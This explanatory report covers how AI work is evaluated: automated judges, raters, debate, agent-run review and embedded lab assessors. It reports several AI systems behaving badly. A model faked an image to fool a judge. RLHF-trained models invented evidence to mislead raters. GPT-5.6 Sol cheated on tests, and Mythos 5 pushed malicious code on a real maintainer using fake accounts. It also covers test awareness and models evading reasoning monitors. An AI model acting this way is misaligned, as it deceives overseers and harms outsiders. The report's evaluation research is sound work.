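The Center for AI Safety built and tested an automated judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. It set the judge's threshold so that four earlier models together passed about 3% of projects, the same rate as with human raters. At that threshold, the judge accepted far too many projects from two newer models.

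| Model | Human raters | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The developers chose the threshold to produce the match in the first row, so the match is not evidence that the judge is accurate. The judge did rank the models well, and its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90. It is useful for finding out which model is ahead, but anyone who used it to estimate how much freelance work AI can do would have been wrong by a factor of two or three. As in the earlier chatbot example, the calibration sample was out of date, this time because the models had improved.

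One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can be fooled. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed model and, instead of rendering it, faked an attractive picture with an image generator. A person who opens the 3D file can see the deception at once, but a judge that operates design software badly may look only at the picture. A judge is likely to have this weakness for the same reason GPT-5.5 couldn't build the model.

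OpenAI's grader for GDPval has similar gaps. It can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks because they require internet access, programming languages other than Python, particular fonts, or the ability to interpret sounds other than speech. It also agrees less with experts when grading work by OpenAI's stronger models. Leaving out the 12 tasks is honest, but it removes some of the work on which human graders are most useful.

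Rubrics help an automated judge only with faults that the rubric writers expected. Artificial Analysis has a sensible partial remedy in its version of a legal test by Harvey, a legal AI company. The judges also check each deliverable against the source documents, and they give no credit to work that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every criterion.

Keeping GDPval's automated judge and correcting it with a few expert labels would save little expert grading. If wins and losses are about equal and ties are rare, the judge's 66% agreement with experts corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The squared correlation is 0.10, which means the judge would replace only about a tenth of the expert labels. Arawjo suggests dropping a judge altogether when this figure is below 0.20. The newer judge in *Joules-to-GDP* agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, which gives a squared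 correlation of about 0.19, but 32 comparisons are too few to show that it is better.

Using fewer experts per attempt saves more. With one expert for each attempt instead of three, GDPval would need 660 comparisons per model instead of 1,980. If the correlation within each task is 0.3, as assumed earlier, the margin of error would grow only from 4.1 points to 4.8. Having a second expert grade perhaps 50 of the attempts would still show how often professionals disagree.

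## Judging work that raters cannot fully check

GDPval's graders had years of experience in the occupation, and they took nearly two hours to grade a task for the first time. Most raters have less knowledge and far less time. Someone with three minutes to judge an answer about a long document can't read the document, so they look for signs of good work, such as a confident explanation, exact figures and quotations. These signs are useful as long as they usually come from careful work. But if a developer trains a model on such raters' approval, the model can raise its score either by being right more often or by producing more of these signs.

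The approval rate doesn't distinguish between the two. If *c* is the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that raters approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve, then

$$\text{approval rate} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose that 80% of the airline chatbot's replies are correct, and that raters approve 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 82%. If a new version is no more accurate but words its mistakes more convincingly, so raters approve half of them, the rate rises to 86%. An automated judge corrected with these raters' labels would overrate the new version too.

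### A study of models that learned to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can have this effect. People are too slow to score every output during training, so developers usually use a reward model, which predicts what human raters would say. Wen and colleagues trained two small language models this way, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training.

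One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

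The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, raters judged answers to 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had written them.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model based on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

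| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Overall approval also rose, by 6 to 14 points, although the models barely became more accurate. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after the change. The raters were not putting in less effort, since the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

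The raters' comments help explain the result. The original reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, and its incorrect programs could pass all of them. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

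### What a later critique found

Researchers who had hoped to build on this study examined its code and found problems. They accept that training models on approval can make them misleading, but doubt this experiment shows that ordinary training does so.

During training on the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the full ones and judged that about 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. The language model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. In the programming task, a length limit cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. A separate limit on output length may have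 encouraged dense code.

The critics re-ran the reading task with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and rewrote the prompts so that the language model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

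In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the truncated stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the original model could not learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the misleading pattern.

The re-run compared the reward model's scores with the correct answers and used no human raters, so it can't show whether people would have found the new model's mistakes convincing. It also didn't cover the reward model behind the 24.1-point rise or the programming task behind the 18.3-point rise.

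The critics printed a reply from the researchers, who say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They say they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that truncation is common among developers with limited computing power. They also say they did not tell the model to deceive anyone or reward deception as such, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. The critics object that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that earlier studies which hid the text gave judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

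The critics are right that this was not a standard training setup. The reward model did not have the passage, so it could not look up a quotation as even a hurried rater can. But their findings do not invalidate the human measurements. Real people who had the passage approved many more wrong answers after the training, whatever caused the model to write them. The study therefore shows that a model can learn from a bad training signal to fool raters like these, and that evaluators cannot detect this from the raters' approval rate. It doesn't show how often ordinary training does this. OpenAI's sycophantic update is better evidence that training on approval can go wrong in a real product, although the fault there was mainly flattery.

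### More time and better sources

The obvious remedy is to give raters more time and let them look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

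Participants were right 74% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted every one of GPT-4's answers. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, and scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who confirmed any of the answer's claims treated this as support for its conclusion. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

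Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the spread suggests that an AI answer can hold back good researchers as well as help weak ones. A team with capable raters could have them work out their own answers before reading the model's.

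*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared raters from Prolific with an AI fact-checker that could search the web. Both checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the raters were more accurate, at 71.3% to 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the fact-checker gave 89.3% accuracy.

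Separate groups of about 70 raters then judged the difficult sentences with different kinds of help from the fact-checker. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quoted passages raised this to 73.3%, and none of the other eight kinds of help made a significant difference. The quotations helped when the fact-checker's own verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

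When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did even better on the sentences it had judged correctly, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had misjudged. With only a quotation, raters still have to decide what it proves, a step that a verdict lets them skip.

In a further round with quoted evidence and majority voting, people and the fact-checker together reached 91.3% accuracy. Part of the gain over the earlier 89.3% may have come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. By the final round, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. Quoted evidence no longer improved individual accuracy, and showing everything lowered it. A team should therefore retest its rating aids as its raters gain experience.

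### Critiques and suggested answers

Models can also help raters by listing possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a trusting reviewer to reject sound code. Reviewers working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

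Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers GPT-5 mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. The tasks covered general knowledge, long texts and detecting deception. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

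This pattern is a problem for evaluation, because overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model is right 95% of the time, and that showing its verdict makes raters 10 points more accurate when it is right and 30 points less accurate when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy changes by

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 30 = +8 \text{ points}$$

The raters now miss many more of the model mistakes that the evaluation is supposed to find, even though the help looks like a success. This becomes easier to overlook as the model improves. A team should therefore use check items to measure raters' accuracy separately on correct and incorrect outputs, with and without the help.

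How much people over-trust automated advice depends on the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It also depends on the rater. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI system's labels on tables of emissions data. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Sceptics changed more labels that were already right, but were more accurate overall. The accuracy of the labels on the first three screens did not affect how people treated the next seven.

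### Debate between models

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a rater decides which is right. Supporters of this method hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If one debater says that a customer has 90 days to claim the bereavement fare, the other can quote the line of the policy that rules this out, and the rater only has to check that line.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debate with 68 people and 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the people held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the person could question either one. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them. With a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy went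 from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was clear among people with mainstream views (15.2 points) but could be chance among sceptics (4.7 points).

The single adviser could be very persuasive when wrong. In 140 sessions it argued against a person who had started with the right answer, and only 49% of those people still had it at the end. People were overconfident with both kinds of help, but less so after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The scores were 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for the adviser. Someone who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25.

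The latest human results are weaker than they look. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

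The debate percentages correspond to 92 people, so the 57.6% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The 8.9-point lead over the adviser group could also be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant and shows that debate corrected some false beliefs, but it does not show that debate made people reliable judges.

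Combining judges' verdicts gave better results. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A team that uses debates should therefore collect separate verdicts and combine them, which is also cheaper than arranging discussions.

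Both studies compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time, which is an easy baseline to beat. In practice, raters usually see a model's own best answer, and a good model is right much more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues ran such a comparison in an earlier experiment with 192 people, using a GPT-3.5 model whose initial answers were 75% correct. People who questioned the model in a chat were right 69% of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, a difference that was not significant overall. The two-sided arguments did improve accuracy on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong. That result is more useful to an evaluator looking for mistakes, although it comes from an exploratory analysis and an old model.

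The two-sided display in Jain and colleagues' study neither misled nor helped people, who may have ignored it. Debate thus seems to reduce over-trust, but there is little evidence that it makes raters much more accurate. It may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that adding a critique turn made a model less likely to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses, but the study involved no human raters.

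### Splitting the task

A rater who can't check a whole report may be able to check one claim in it. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini split each question into smaller ones (about nine on average), answer them, and send the ones where its confidence was below 0.8 to people. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

On the low-confidence questions, this raised accuracy by 25 points for questions about long passages, 18 for very hard academic questions and 10 for factual questions that required a web search, but reduced it by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the 122 questions came from eight datasets, about 15 per dataset.

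Splitting a question into smaller ones did not help at all with detecting deception. Given a conversation in which an AI system might be acting deceptively, the model produced questions about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People could therefore answer every question correctly and still miss the deception. Someone has to check that the smaller questions together cover the original one.

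Xu and colleagues report that splitting a task into smaller questions did not cause the over-reliance they saw with suggested answers, and they attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers to the smaller questions. But they also describe a method in which people did see those answers. Until this contradiction is resolved, the result is weak evidence that splitting a task avoids over-reliance.

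The parts can also be divided among specialists. A heart specialist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from labels like this, which rule out one wrong answer without giving the right one. Suppose each question has *K* options and the one ruled out is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. A model that answers wrongly will then choose the ruled-out option one time in *K* − 1. If *r* is the share of all questions on which it does so,

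$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)\,r$$

If each question has four options and the model picks the ruled-out one on 5% of questions, its estimated accuracy is 85%. In this example, the team would need about 3.4 times as many labels that rule out an option as ordinary labels for the same margin of error. That is worthwhile only if specialists can rule answers out much more easily than they can find the right one. The estimate will be biased if specialists tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, since a good model rarely chooses it.

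### When a machine can check the proof

The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are also too long and difficult for most people to check. If a proof is written formally, a proof checker such as Lean can check every step, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. Once the proof passes, experts can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

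They still have to do this carefully. Suppose the airline proves that its refund program never pays a claim the policy forbids. If someone entered the mistaken 90-day rule as the policy, the proof is valid but the program still pays refunds it shouldn't. The proof can't reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in what the airline asked the checker to prove.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published paper and Lean version made a narrower claim than the announcement. The proof shows that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean checker confirms that result, but a mathematician has to explain how much the outside force matters and what remains to be proved without it.

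The checker can't determine who deserves credit either. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about the role of unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Answering them requires evidence of who knew what and when, which the proof does not contain.

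## Reviewing agent runs and updating tests as models improve

Evaluating an agent requires checking how it reached its result as well as the result itself. Suppose the airline lets its chatbot issue refunds. In one run, the database ends up correct, but the agent opened three other passengers' bookings along the way. In another, the agent found the expected answers in a stray file and copied them. In a third, the agent failed because the booking system was down. A check of the final database would pass the first two runs and fail the third, and all three results would be misleading.

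### What a final score leaves out

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with the cheating runs:

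| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it suits a customer who wants the work done honestly. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data on several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge how capable the model was.

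A single run can involve both a broken environment and harmful actions along the way. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

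Cyber Daily reports that, according to AISI, a configuration error had left the challenge with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more transgressive methods. A failing score was therefore not evidence of a model's lack of skill, though the runs did contain important evidence about its conduct.

AISI discovered this from unusual data transfers that its security team noticed leaving its research systems, rather than from the scores. Any review of agent runs should therefore include network logs that the agent can't alter. Reading a few runs would have been a poor substitute. A reviewer who read ten of Mythos 5's 43 runs at random would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine, but only a 23% chance of seeing the worst.

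### Searching runs that are too long to read

Anthropic had to search on a much larger scale after its models got into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 runs, which found three incidents. To disclose quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, staff assembling records for METR came across that set, which contained a fourth incident.

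Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million runs. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million runs to Claude for review. A person reading one run per minute would need about 77 working years to get through those. The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four were also already known, so engineers could have designed the scan with them in mind. Other teams can learn more from the first scan, which missed the fourth incident because it never looked at the right runs. They should start from a complete list of runs instead of asking a model to find the relevant ones.

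For a smaller collection, software such as Docent, from the research group Transluce, or Inspect Scout can put a question to a language model about every run. The people still have most of the thinking to do:

1. Read a few dozen random runs from start to finish and note anything odd. Nobody can search for a fault that nobody has imagined.
2. Turn each concern into a question with a checkable answer. "Did the agent open a booking that belongs to another customer?" works better than "Did the agent behave badly?"
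3. Have the model answer for every run and give the numbers of the steps that support its answer.
4. Read those steps in the original log. A summary may simply repeat the agent's own account of what it did.
5. Read a random sample of the runs the model did not flag.

The last step measures what the search misses. In an invented example, the airline searches 10,000 runs for agents that open the wrong booking. The model flags 300, and people confirm 120 of them. They also read 200 of the 9,700 unflagged runs and find two more cases. The estimated share of cases that the search caught is

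$$\frac{120}{120 + 9{,}700 \times \frac{2}{200}} = \frac{120}{217} \approx 55\%$$

With only two cases in the sample, the 95% interval for this share runs from roughly 26% to 91%. So even if people confirmed every hit, the search may have missed most of the problem. The team can get a second estimate by planting runs with a known fault, as with check items, but that estimate applies only to the kind of fault they planted.

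The airline should measure these error rates for each question. A tool that reliably finds wrong bookings may be bad at recognising a misleading promise, so a published error rate from other runs wouldn't apply. Reading runs in full also takes a long time. Checking research agents took 75 minutes per run, and at that rate 200 full readings would take 250 hours. A reviewer who only needs to check the booking lookups could go straight to them and finish much sooner. Reviewers should keep full readings for the first step, when they don't yet know what to look for.

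### Replaying an incident

Reading a run shows what an agent did, but rarely why. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" and reasoned that they were simulated. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario at AISI with different information to test whether this was an honest mistake that better information would have corrected.

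They could do this because when a run gets too long for the model to process at once, software replaces the earlier steps with a summary and the model continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program, which had no internet access, generated simulated responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real world. Separately, the investigators gave the model the same summary and asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whom it would harm.

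After about four added facts, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every replay, even with 16 added facts. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but an instruction that plain should have brought it to zero. (Such an instruction would normally come from the user or developer, and a model might give more weight to it there.)

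So misunderstanding alone does not explain the incident. A questionnaire about ethics would also have been misleading, because the model's answers improved while its conduct stayed the same. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between answers and conduct.

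Järviniemi and colleagues also compiled 15 kinds of argument that they judged plainly invalid. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human maintainer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than any other model compared, including less capable Anthropic models, and they always supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. The researchers think this is probably "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model finish its task.

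Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was biased towards concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer was a real person, so bad arguments would tend to point towards "simulated" even if the model were just careless. But Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without new evidence, which is easier to explain by motivated reasoning than by carelessness. A replay with a simulated maintainer would separate the two explanations.

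According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's own analysis of a separate incident found that its monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An automated reader that accepts an agent's explanation without checking it may pass the run, but a person can catch the error by checking facts such as whether the maintainer exists.

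The investigators then built 100 simulated challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. Eight models took part:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
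| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The bottom two models have the same score, but they gave different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack if they were removed, while Opus 5.5 mostly said the attack was wrong. Reviewers can find this difference only by reading the runs, which are imperfect evidence because the reasons are the models' own accounts and were often mixed.

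### When a model recognises the test

The low attack rates for newer Anthropic models may overstate how much the models have improved. These models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test (a test of whether they behave as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. In the replays, such awareness generally led models not to attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the low rates.

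A little arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. If a model recognises the test in a share *r* of runs and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves in a share *b* of the others, then

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-r)\,b$$

Say *b* is 10%. If the model recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8%. If the next model recognises 90%, the measured rate is 1%. This looks like an eightfold improvement, even though behaviour outside recognised tests hasn't changed.

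A different kind of suspicion can make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. The investigators therefore left it out of their analysis of the replays, and its 32% in the table is hard to interpret. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 reasoned that way about a real maintainer.

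The problem has continued with newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected that it was being evaluated. It also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A clean result from such a model is weaker evidence than the same result from one that rarely detects tests.

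GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly overtly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

Evaluators can count how often a model mentions being tested and report its behaviour separately for runs with and without such mentions. This only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, and the tests it recognises may differ from the rest in other ways. When investigators asked Mythos 5 afterwards what its task had been for, 45% of its answers said it was an alignment test. That was far more than its reasoning during the runs had suggested, although the question itself may have prompted some of those answers. Where customers' privacy allows, records of real use are better evidence because they show behaviour in situations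 that no tester staged.

### Reviewers inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators usually can't see records of how an AI company uses its models internally. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Such testing also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all of its internal use. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside reviewers work inside their companies.

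Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

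The first results followed on 5 November. METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in the narrow categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

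METR was free to disagree with Anthropic and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms differ by assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will study whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain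 the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he considers the assessors credible and the investigations valuable. The pilot still improves on METR's June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose text OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. METR said at the time that the public shouldn't treat that review as robust formal oversight.

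Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR is small, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October terms came later but don't remove these objections. Both AI companies invited their reviewers, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government inspectors. The arrangement is better understood as a source of information than as a form of control. Publishing the questions, methods and share of redacted evidence would make that information easier to judge. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, points out that access alone isn't enough. Evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

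### Auditing the test items

Tests need review as much as models do. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark from METR's study of maintainers, seemed fairly sound in June 2025. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimated that month that 5% to 10% of its tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, found 14 of them faulty, and applied that rate to all the unsolved and rarely solved tasks. Reviewing the tasks models fail is an efficient way to find ones that reject good work, but it can't find tasks that accept bad work, because models pass those.

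OpenAI later dropped the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

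The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little of the requested feature, which was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Model-assisted review was useful but more lenient, especially about missing requirements. People also noticed missing requirements more readily in the maintainer study.

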